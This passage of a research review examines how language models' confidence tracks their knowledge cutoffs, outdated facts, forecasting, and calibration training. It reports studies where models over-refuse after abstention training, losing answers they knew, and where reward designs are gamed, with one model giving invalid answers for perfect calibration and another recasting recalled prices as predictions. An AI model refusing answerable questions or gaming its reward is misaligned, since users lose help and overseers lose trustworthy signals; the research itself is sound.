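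### Measured cutoffs depend on the kind of fact

Qian and colleagues define a model's measured cutoff as the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its 2015–2020 level. They also record when its claims of knowledge fell below half their 2015–2020 level.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured on financial facts | Claims end | Measured on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
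| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | Third quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | – |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | First quarter of 2023 | Second quarter of 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 | First quarter of 2023 | October 2023 |

Llama's answers still included claims of knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. When Qian and colleagues lowered the thresholds, Llama's gap was still six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's widened from one quarter to six, which makes the GPT-4o result less certain.

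The last column comes from Pęzik and colleagues. Llama's knowledge of news events lasted until October 2023, more than two years longer than its knowledge of financial facts. The two tests define the cutoff differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. A prominent news story soon appears in many documents, while few people mention the exact dollar-yen rate for a particular month. A model's knowledge should fade earlier for the kinds of facts people write about less often. Before the cutoff, then, recent facts seem to pose the same problem as obscure ones, since few documents mention either.

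It also suggests why Llama kept making claims about dates beyond its knowledge. For early 2023, its training data probably still contained plenty of general text about inflation and interest rates but too little about individual monthly values, so the subject would have been familiar even though the details were missing. This is only a possible explanation, since nobody examined Llama's internal activity on these questions.

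How much the models claimed to know also varied with the type of fact. GPT-5 got 59% of share prices right, or about 45% after correcting for guesses among four options, but claimed to know only 5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know 2% of share prices and got 49% right. GPT-4o claimed to know none and got 33% right, only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. On economic figures, Llama claimed to know more than it got right (53% against 32%). The gap between accuracy and claims was much smaller on Federal Reserve decisions, ranging from −16 to +4 points across the four models.

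GPT-5's apparent underclaiming about share prices may be partly justified. The wrong options differ from the right one by about one typical monthly change, so a model with a rough memory of Intel's share price could choose $55.51 from a list without being able to recall it. Such a model could reasonably say that it doesn't know the exact value. A test that required models to write the price themselves would show how much of the underclaiming comes from the difference between recognizing a price and recalling it.

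The wording of the prompt also changes these claims. Qian and colleagues asked models to predict each value, then asked again with an instruction to answer as if it were the end of the previous month. With that instruction, GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. It was still recalling past prices but described them as predictions. Anyone testing a model's forecasts on events from its training period could easily mistake this recall for an ability to forecast.

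### Facts that have changed

Thin data can't explain why a model gets a famous fact wrong after it has changed. Thousands of documents may name the previous prime minister, so the model has good evidence for an answer that was correct until recently. The name is familiar, the model gives it each time it is asked, and its token probability is high.

Suppose a model is right about 95% of national leaders and 95% of capital cities at its cutoff, and states 95% confidence in both. One leader in five is replaced each year, while the capitals stay the same. After t years, its accuracy on leaders is

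$$A_t = 0.95 \times 0.8^{\,t}$$

| Time since cutoff | Accuracy on capitals | Overconfidence on capitals | Accuracy on leaders | Overconfidence on leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| One year | 95% | 0 | 76% | +19 points |
| Two years | 95% | 0 | 61% | +34 points |

The two subjects started out equally well documented and equally easy. Their calibration diverged only because facts about leaders change more often, so calibration can vary between subjects for a reason unrelated to how well the training data cover them. A model could correct for this by lowering its confidence according to how often such facts change, much as the best models on LifeEval accounted for the chance of dying at each age. But this correction requires the time elapsed since the model's cutoff, and the model can get today's date only from the prompt or a tool.

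Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for a signal in models' internal activity that marks outdated facts. They used dated records from Wikidata, a public database, to label 3,511 questions by whether the answer had changed after each model's cutoff. They then trained a simple predictor on the internal activity and tested it on facts it hadn't seen. They found a signal that predicted whether the answer had changed, and it was separate from the signals for the model's correctness and confidence.

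This result suggests that outdated facts are a different problem from obscure ones. A model's internal uncertainty is at least some guide to whether it will be wrong on obscure questions, but it can be low for a changed fact even while other internal activity indicates that the answer is probably out of date. Because the change happened after training, that activity probably reflects which kinds of fact tend to change, and perhaps how old the model's information is.

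Rules and standards also go out of date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model relied on older, less protective American standards, didn't mention that the European Union had adopted this level as a limit in February 2024, and gave no sign that its information might be out of date. The question didn't ask about anything recent, so nothing in its wording indicated that the date mattered.

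### Forecasting what nobody knows yet

To forecast an event, a model has to judge how likely it is, as weather forecasters do, because there is no answer yet for it to have learned. Models could be less overconfident on forecasts than on trivia, since people also give more moderate probabilities when they see an outcome as a matter of chance.

Four studies have tested models on questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, reported small calibration errors, while Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reported very large ones. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared events before and after the cutoff, and Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, compared forecasts with and without news. The models had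 very different information to work with:

| Study | Questions | Information given to the models |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,367 events, 76% of them in sport | News reports and current market prices |
| Nel | 300 questions on 13 subjects | The question and the rules for settling it |
| Li and colleagues | 3,000 questions on nine subjects | The question |
| Karkar and Chopra | 150 questions on six subjects | The question and its date, with or without news |

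When given news and market prices, Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.041, GPT-5 0.042 and Grok 4 0.043. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash did somewhat worse, at 0.060 and 0.067. All five were better calibrated than the market prices, which had an ECE of 0.069 when treated as probabilities.

But a market price is already a good estimate of the probability, and a model that copied it would have had an ECE of 0.069. In a smaller experiment with 100 events, Yang and colleagues found that models given only prices had Brier scores almost as good as those of models given prices and news, while models given neither had the worst scores. The low ECE therefore shows that models can use good probability estimates sensibly, and sometimes improve on them, but not that their confidence reflects the limits of their own knowledge.

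Nel gave the models neither news nor prices and reported ECE between 0.120 and 0.395. Much of this range seems to come from models misunderstanding the prompt, which asked for a "yes" or "no" answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that answered "no" and was 90% sure should have written 10. GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to only 69 of the 300 questions, yet 299 of its confidence numbers were in the top half of the scale. It evidently gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose, but the scoring treated that number as the probability of "yes".

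The published figures fit this explanation closely. GPT-5.2's numbers averaged about 80%, and 40% of the events happened. The difference almost exactly matches its ECE of 0.395. Nel also reports an average confidence that avoids the problem by counting a number below 50% as confidence in "no". The last column of the table below subtracts accuracy from that average.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Numbers in the top half of the scale | Published ECE | Overconfidence in the chosen answer |
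|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | +4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | +9.4 points |
| Kimi K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | +12.3 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | +16.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | +14.8 points |

All five models were still overconfident, but by far less than the published ECE suggests. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration is based mainly on GPT-5.2 having the highest ECE. By the corrected measure, GPT-5.2 was slightly less overconfident than Qwen3 235B, and the evidence that reasoning harms calibration is much weaker.

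Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model that mostly followed the instruction, so its ECE of 0.120 is the most trustworthy. Even that figure probably overstates its miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance with 300 questions spread over ten bins as Claude's were. News and market prices could explain the small remaining difference from Yang and colleagues' results, although the two studies also used different models and questions.

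### Forecasts before and after the cutoff

Li and colleagues found that calibration can improve after the cutoff. They gave four Claude models and two Qwen models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, which had been settled either by the end of 2024 or from the end of June 2025 onwards. For Claude Opus, they split the Brier score into the parts that Murphy defined:

| Part of the Brier score | Earlier questions | Later questions |
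|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty in the outcomes | 0.233 | 0.215 |

Calibration error here is a mean square, so its square root gives the typical gap, which is about 15 percentage points on earlier questions and 11 on later ones. The later figure is close to Claude Opus 4.5's result in Nel's test, where models also worked without news or prices. The two periods' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

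Resolution fell at the same time, so the forecasts were worse at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. The models' errors also became more similar on later questions, and Li and colleagues suggest that the models were defaulting to the same cautious estimates. A model can become better calibrated by staying closer to the base rate when it has no other information.

 

About 480 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1,152 later questions were settled before its stated training cutoff of January 2026, so they were not new to the model. The comparison is cleaner for Claude Opus 4.1, whose cutoff is March 2025.

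Prominence had opposite effects in the two periods. Before the cutoff, all four Claude models had better Brier scores on heavily traded questions than on lightly traded ones. After it, they had better scores on the lightly traded ones. The differences were small, at most 0.026. Prominence helps a model only if the training data include the outcome, so events after the cutoff pose a different problem from obscure events before it.

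Neither study of event categories shows that models are better calibrated on some kinds of event than others. Sonnet 4.5's Brier score was 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports, but Brier scores also depend on how predictable the outcomes are. Karkar and Chopra report ECE for each category, and GPT-5's ranged from 0.09 on geopolitics to 0.26 on sports. But each category had only 25 questions, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have an ECE of 0.15 on so few.

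Their results may reflect the same misunderstanding as Nel's. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers were probabilities of "yes" that agreed with its answers, the squared error would be at most 0.25 for each right answer and at most 1 for each wrong one, so the score could not exceed 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.34.

### Whether web search removes the problem

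A model with a search tool can look up events after its cutoff, but it has to identify when a search is needed. If it searches only when its confidence is low, it will look up an unfamiliar name but not who the prime minister is, even if its high-confidence answer is out of date. The findings of Elbadry and colleagues suggest that a system should also search for the kinds of facts that change over time, even when the model's confidence is high.

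Search also can't find information that nobody has published yet. In 2026 the British charity Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims that had just begun to circulate, and found 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, so they evidently had access to recent pages. In the first days after an event, the web has little reliable information, so a model that searches it has much the same problem as one whose training data have just ended.

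Chatbots can still get established facts wrong. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some treated outdated policies or figures as current.

Finding a source doesn't make a model cautious about it either. Fortune (2025) describes a Columbia study of AI search tools in which ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 news articles, signalled doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered, so the tools differed in how often they guessed, as models without search do. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found that four assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of answers, according to Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025). Both studies tested products that developers have since replaced.

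Retrieved text can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines this failure with outdated documents, and Karkar and Chopra found similar failures with recent news. When they asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, a model without news correctly answered "no". After reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, it answered "yes" with 65% confidence. Averaged over their six categories, news improved GPT-5's Brier score from about 0.23 to 0.21 but left its ECE at about 0.2.

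## Whether a model can be trained to know where its knowledge ends

Developers can train a model to be less confident on questions it tends to get wrong, but it is harder to establish what the model learns from this. It may learn to use a general signal that it lacks an answer, in which case its calibration should also improve in subjects the training left out. Or it may learn a habit that suits the training questions, such as stating about 60% confidence because it got about 60% of them right. Either could improve calibration on new questions of the same kind, so most of the useful evidence comes from questions unlike those in training.

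### Predicting whether the model knows the answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(IK), which discriminated well on PopQA in recent tests. The researchers asked a model with 52 billion parameters each trivia question 30 times, then trained an extra output of the network to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. If the model was right 20 times, the ideal prediction was 67%. The original model still supplied the answers, so the method left accuracy unchanged.

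The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. To test them on other kinds of questions, Kadavath and colleagues compared a predictor trained only on trivia with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, programming and LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier score, trivia training | Brier score, four-task training |
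|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The predictor trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, which is why further training could cut the Brier score so sharply. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by predicting 50% every time. Its errors on unfamiliar tasks came mostly from underconfidence. Training on four tasks improved discrimination on GSM8K, but it also shifted the predictions from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

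A predictor could achieve some of this transfer by judging how hard a question is for any model, without any information about what its own model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using only trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's mean prediction was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model B got right. Model B's was 48% on the questions only it got right and 41% on model A's. If the predictions had reflected difficulty alone, both models should have rated the same set of questions higher. The predictions did reflect some information about each model's own knowledge, but it moved them by only about six points.

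Question difficulty also can't easily explain why the predictions changed with new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the larger model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the predictor had trained only on questions without supporting text.

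### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used a model's own mistakes to teach it when to decline. They first asked the model every training question. In the main version of their method, each training example gives the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if not. In a variant, a phrase such as "It is not known" replaces the answer to every question the model had got wrong, so the trained model either answers or declines.

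The researchers trained on half the subject areas of MMLU and of ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and tested on the other half. The table gives results for the variant on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Of the questions the original model got right, the last column gives the share that the trained model declined to answer, calculated from the published rates.

| Questions | Answered | Right, of those answered | Right after ordinary fine-tuning | Known answers lost |
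|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained areas | 44% | 87% | 67% | 17% |
| ParaRel, other areas | 30% | 76% | 42% | 40% |
| MMLU, trained areas | 43% | 57% | 43% | 43% |
| MMLU, other areas | 48% | 67% | 51% | 37% |

The model remained selective in areas it had not trained on, which supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that declining is a general skill. But on ParaRel, it refused 40% of the questions it had been able to answer in those areas, compared with 17% in the areas it had trained on.

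The MMLU losses look worse than they are because each question has four options, and the original model got many right by luck. On the questions that the trained model declined, the original model's accuracy was 31% in the trained areas and 34% in the others, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. ParaRel questions have no options, so the correct answers lost there are more likely to reflect knowledge.

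Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the ParaRel areas left out of training, the model gave about 23 right answers and 7 wrong ones per 100 questions, while the model with ordinary fine-tuning gave 42 right and 58 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the scores are 16 and −16. In the trained areas, both models score about 33 under the same rule, so refusing to answer did not improve the score there.

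The main version of R-Tuning also declined 96% to 98% of unanswerable questions on three tests, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. These tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

### When declining becomes a habit

A developer can also reward declining directly. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes one such method, TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and some value r for an abstention. A model with probability p of being right then earns more by answering only if

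$$p - (1-p) > r, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

With r at zero, it should answer above 50%. With r at 0.5, it should answer above 75%.

In practice, a model may never find that threshold. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching. A reward of just 0.05 for refusing led an agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time, probably because a new agent seldom finds the right answer, so refusing earns more reward at first, and an agent that almost always refuses can't learn to answer better. Teaching by example had the opposite problem, with refusal rates stuck at around 10% to 13%. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) likewise notes that training of this kind can leave a model refusing too much or still making things up.

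*REIN* (2026) tries to prevent needless refusals by having the model attempt each question several times. If any attempt succeeds, the method penalises abstentions on that question. This protects knowledge the model can recall only some of the time, but it risks encouraging guesses, because a model with a 10% chance of answering correctly will succeed at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time.

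A confidence threshold chosen on one set of questions can be useless on another. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold to keep errors within a limit on MMLU, then applied it to ARC, a test of school science. For the Qwen and Gemma models it studied, the threshold ruled out every ARC question. A threshold moved from Natural Questions to TriviaQA also ruled out every question, even though both sets consist of general factual questions. A developer who used one threshold for all subjects could therefore prevent a model from answering questions in subjects it knows well.

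### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Ordinary fine-tuning may teach a model to state things it has no basis for, because if people write the example answers, some will contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used ten different prompts to collect 170 answers per fact, and counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

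The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance, it had learned few of them, and they had done almost no harm. With longer training they did considerable harm. If K and U are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown facts the model has learned, its accuracy on new questions was approximately

$$\text{same kinds of fact: } 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U \qquad \text{other kinds: } 36.2 + 3.2K - 3.0U$$

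in percentage points. The damage therefore spread to kinds of fact that the training didn't cover, at a little over a third of the strength. It also reached facts the model had known best. After full training on unknown facts alone, accuracy on those fell to 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

The model answered every question, so lower accuracy meant more false answers. But Gekhman and colleagues didn't measure confidence, and a model that had forgotten facts would also give more false answers. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) makes a stronger claim in its title.

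Fine-tuning a model only on the facts it knows best isn't ideal. PaLM 2-S reached 43.6% accuracy after fine-tuning on facts it sometimes got right, compared with 40.5% after fine-tuning on facts it always got right.

These results also bear on R-Tuning, whose main version includes in its training data the correct answers to questions the model had failed. Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the data, which probably limited the harm. Longer training could also make the labels wrong, because they record what the model knew before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes what it knows.

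### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a probability with each answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

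$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is never positive and disappears when q equals p, so the best report is the true probability, and it earns p² on average. For a model with a 30% chance of being right, honesty earns 0.09, while claiming 90% earns

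$$0.3^2 - (0.9-0.3)^2 = 0.09 - 0.36 = -0.27$$

A reward for correctness alone would have paid 0.3 in both cases.

The model also has a reason to give its best answer, because p² rises with p. That isn't true of every scoring rule. If the penalty is the logarithmic score, honest reporting earns

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is negative whenever p is below about 65%. A model could do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, for a reward of zero. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a simple prediction game, where a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer nearly every time. Its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. The version with the squared penalty got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse and was only slightly worse.

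Rewarding calibration alone has the same flaw. When Damani and colleagues removed the point for correctness and applied the calibration reward to the whole reply, accuracy fell to zero.

### Why the reward doesn't secure calibration in each subject

The derivation concerns one question with a known p. Training reveals only whether each answer was right, not p, so a model can match its confidence to p only as far as it can tell questions apart.

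Take the earlier model that was right on 90% of geography questions and 60% of law questions. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of each and gives the same confidence to both. The reward is then highest at 75%, the confidence at which the errors in the two subjects cancel. Reporting 90% and 60% separately would earn more, but not by much. For a subject that makes up a share s of the training questions, the gain per question from treating it separately is

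$$s(1-s)(p_1-p_2)^2$$

where p₁ and p₂ are accuracy in that subject and in the rest. With equal shares, the gain is 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225. If law makes up only 1% of the questions, the gain falls to 0.0009, even though the single best report, 89.7%, now leaves the model almost 30 points overconfident in law.

A model with unlimited training would still achieve that gain, provided it could distinguish legal questions from geography questions. With limited training, the incentive is strong for common subjects and very weak for rare ones. For subjects missing from the training set, there is no incentive, so any improvement has to come from what the model learned elsewhere.

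### Results on trained and untrained subjects

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where each question comes with ten paragraphs and requires the model to combine facts from two of them. They removed one of the useful paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, to vary how much of the needed information the model had. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers.

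| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, ordinary | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (trained) | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
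| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

RLCR made calibration on HotpotQA almost perfect with hardly any loss of accuracy. On the six tests the model wasn't trained on, average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. The model could answer every question, so no answers were lost to refusal, but a user who ignored answers below 50% confidence would lose some correct ones.

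The remaining calibration errors follow a familiar pattern. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was so high that most of the error there must be underconfidence, and accuracy on SimpleQA was so low that most of the error there must be overconfidence. If all of the error was in those directions, mean confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA. Confidence would then rise by 15 points from SimpleQA to CommonsenseQA while accuracy rose by 79, a slope of about 0.19. On that line, confidence equals accuracy at about 54%, which is between the model's accuracy on the altered HotpotQA questions (44%) and on the original ones (62%).

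The difficulty view predicts this for a judge who can't tell how hard an unfamiliar test is and so assumes its usual success rate. It would also explain why calibration carried over so well to TriviaQA, where accuracy happened to be about the same as on HotpotQA. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR made calibration worse. The ordinary model was nearly always close to certain, which by chance was almost right because it scored 91% on that test.

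But more than a lower average confidence carried over. The ordinary model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on every test in the table, so it didn't help identify mistakes. After RLCR, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on all of them, though only slightly on GPQA. When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (it was Annick Bricaud), both models made up a winner. The ordinary model gave 100% confidence, while the RLCR model gave 25% after writing that the name it had produced was not well known in the field.

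Results on a single subject the model wasn't trained on can be misleading. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict whether the ordinary model was right. One version had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA, far better than RLCR, but 0.63 on GSM8K. Its average confidence on GSM8K must have been around 17%, although 80% of the answers were right. It looked well calibrated on SimpleQA because its confidence was low and nearly all the answers there were wrong.

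Calibration also depended on the training subject. An RLCR model trained on mathematics was better calibrated than the one trained on HotpotQA when tested on MATH-500 (an ECE of 0.12 against 0.19) and GSM8K (0.12 against 0.20), but worse on HotpotQA (0.18 against 0.03) and SimpleQA (0.54 against 0.34). Another version, which first learned to imitate examples of careful self-assessment, was better calibrated on average, but its accuracy on untrained subjects was almost nine points lower than with ordinary training. It often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in its place, a behavior carried over from its mathematics training. Adding one line to the prompt recovered six of those points.

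Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the same squared penalty more directly. They take the model's probability for every confidence it might state, from 0% to 100%, and penalise each one according to how far it is from the outcome. If the model gives probability $w_i$ to stating i%, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

On average, this is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. About 2,000 training questions were enough. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B before training, after training on HotpotQA, and after training on GSM8K instead. The accuracy listed after training is for the HotpotQA version.

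| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE, HotpotQA training | ECE, GSM8K training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.2% | 33.2% | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.231 |
| TriviaQA | 74.4% | 72.0% | 0.190 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 37.3% | 37.0% | 0.377 | 0.196 | 0.226 |
| StrategyQA, implicit reasoning | 71.1% | 66.8% | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 79.7% | 78.5% | 0.190 | 0.128 | 0.075 |

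Training on either mathematics or HotpotQA improved calibration on all five tests, which is hard to explain if the model had learned only the average accuracy of its training questions. Yet expected calibration error (ECE) on each subject was lowest after training on that subject, and on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, training on mathematics helped less than training on HotpotQA. The improvement also varied between models. After HotpotQA training, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.677 to 0.103 for a Ministral model but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for a Qwen model.

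### Transfer between subjects in newer tests

Research from 2026 suggests that confidence training carries over best between similar tasks. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained models on PopQA and tested them on TriviaQA. On a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that groups answers by meaning, its method averaged 0.067, compared with 0.085 for standard preference training, and it did not reduce accuracy. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, so the test differed only modestly from the training set.

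Transferring calibration from mathematics to factual questions is a harder test. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and improved their calibration on GPQA and TriviaQA, but it treats SimpleQA as a more extreme shift to be interpreted separately. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses a companion model to estimate confidence, and that model stayed well calibrated when it moved from mathematics to factual questions. The behaviourally calibrated model described earlier, trained only on mathematics, also improved on SimpleQA.

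*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found less transfer between domains. It trained predictors on models' internal activity in one domain and tested them in another without further training. The predictors worked on datasets that called for similar reasoning, but gave no consistent benefit between factual recall, logic and mathematics, so they did not detect a universal signal of not knowing, if one exists. This doesn't contradict the RLCR result, because RLCR changes the model itself, while these predictors only read its internal activity.

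Whether a correction transfers can depend on difficulty, even within a subject. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted corrections to models' confidence on GSM8K and on a harder version of it. The correction from GSM8K improved calibration on the harder version, but the correction from the harder version generally worsened calibration on GSM8K. A correction learned where the model often fails probably lowers confidence too much where it usually succeeds. Someone who tests transfer only to harder subjects could therefore mistake a general drop in confidence for self-knowledge.

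### When the model's knowledge changes

A stricter test holds the questions fixed and changes what the model knows. If confidence reflects knowledge, it should rise when the model learns an answer and fall when it loses one. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in pretraining. They trained the Olmo 3 models to state confidence using checkpoints from the first 30% of pretraining, then applied that training to checkpoints from 40% onwards.

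They also selected the questions that one later checkpoint answered correctly and another got wrong. A method that judges only difficulty can't do well on these, because both checkpoints got the same questions. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA.

| Source of confidence | 7B, all questions | 7B, changed answers | 32B, all questions | 32B, changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from an early checkpoint | 0.839 | 0.500 | 0.832 | 0.500 |
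| Assuming later checkpoints are right | 0.530 | 0.627 | 0.548 | 0.712 |
| Trained on early checkpoints | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.860 | 0.688 |
| Trained on the later checkpoints | 0.890 | 0.795 | 0.898 | 0.827 |
| Agreement among answers, no training | 0.884 | 0.733 | 0.903 | 0.808 |

In the first row, confidence copied from an early checkpoint predicted which questions a later checkpoint would get right with an AUROC above 0.83, despite using no information about the later checkpoint or its answers. Models at different stages tend to get the same questions right, so a high AUROC on an ordinary test can come from identifying generally easy questions, even without information about the model being tested.

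On the changed answers, training on early checkpoints helped the smaller model. It helped the larger model less, and assuming that the later checkpoint was right gave a higher AUROC than the training did. Still, part of what the models learned tracked their knowledge. After adjusting for the tendency of later checkpoints to be right, the larger model was more confident in its correct version of an answer than in its incorrect one about 64% of the time. Measuring agreement among repeated answers, which needs no training, worked much better for that model.

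Wang and colleagues argue that many different ways of producing confidence fit the same training questions, and only some depend on what the model knows. In one experiment, they trained confidence on two checkpoints at once but replaced the correct labels for one with random labels. The model's confidence became nearly useless on the checkpoint with random labels and stayed as good as before on the other. Confidence that works well on one version of a model therefore may not work well on the next. Training on several checkpoints together helped, presumably because it favours signals they share.

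The benefit of this training also depended on the subject. On biomedical questions, which none of the training covered, the advantage of training on the later checkpoints largely disappeared, and both kinds of training gave similarly poor results.

### Dates, missing memories and stale ones

The checkpoint tests cover the effect of a model reading more, not the effect of the world changing. None of these training studies tested whether better confidence estimates on ordinary questions carry over to recent events, so any conclusion about this has to rest partly on how the methods work.

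Questions that mention a date are the easy case. If the training set includes questions about events after the cutoff, the model will get nearly all of them wrong, and any of these methods will lower its confidence or lead it to decline. It can satisfy the reward by being unsure about anything after a certain month, without any awareness of what is in its memory. This rule would still be useful, and it resembles what GPT-5 did when it disclaimed virtually every financial fact after its measured cutoff.

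But the rule depends on having the right date. Llama 3.3's knowledge of financial figures ended more than two years before its knowledge of news, so no single month suits both. A developer who reused the training examples for a successor with newer data would also teach it to say it doesn't know about events that it does know about. Relabelling the examples according to the new model's own answers, as R-Tuning does, would avoid that.

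When a question about a recent fact has no date, the model has to detect that the fact is missing from its memory. A familiar name in the question can make this harder, as it can with obscure facts. Training on obscure questions might therefore help with undated recent ones, though RLCR's results on SimpleQA suggest that it would help only partly. Moreover, the altered HotpotQA questions lacked a paragraph in the prompt, and a model can learn to detect missing text in a prompt without learning to detect gaps in its memory.

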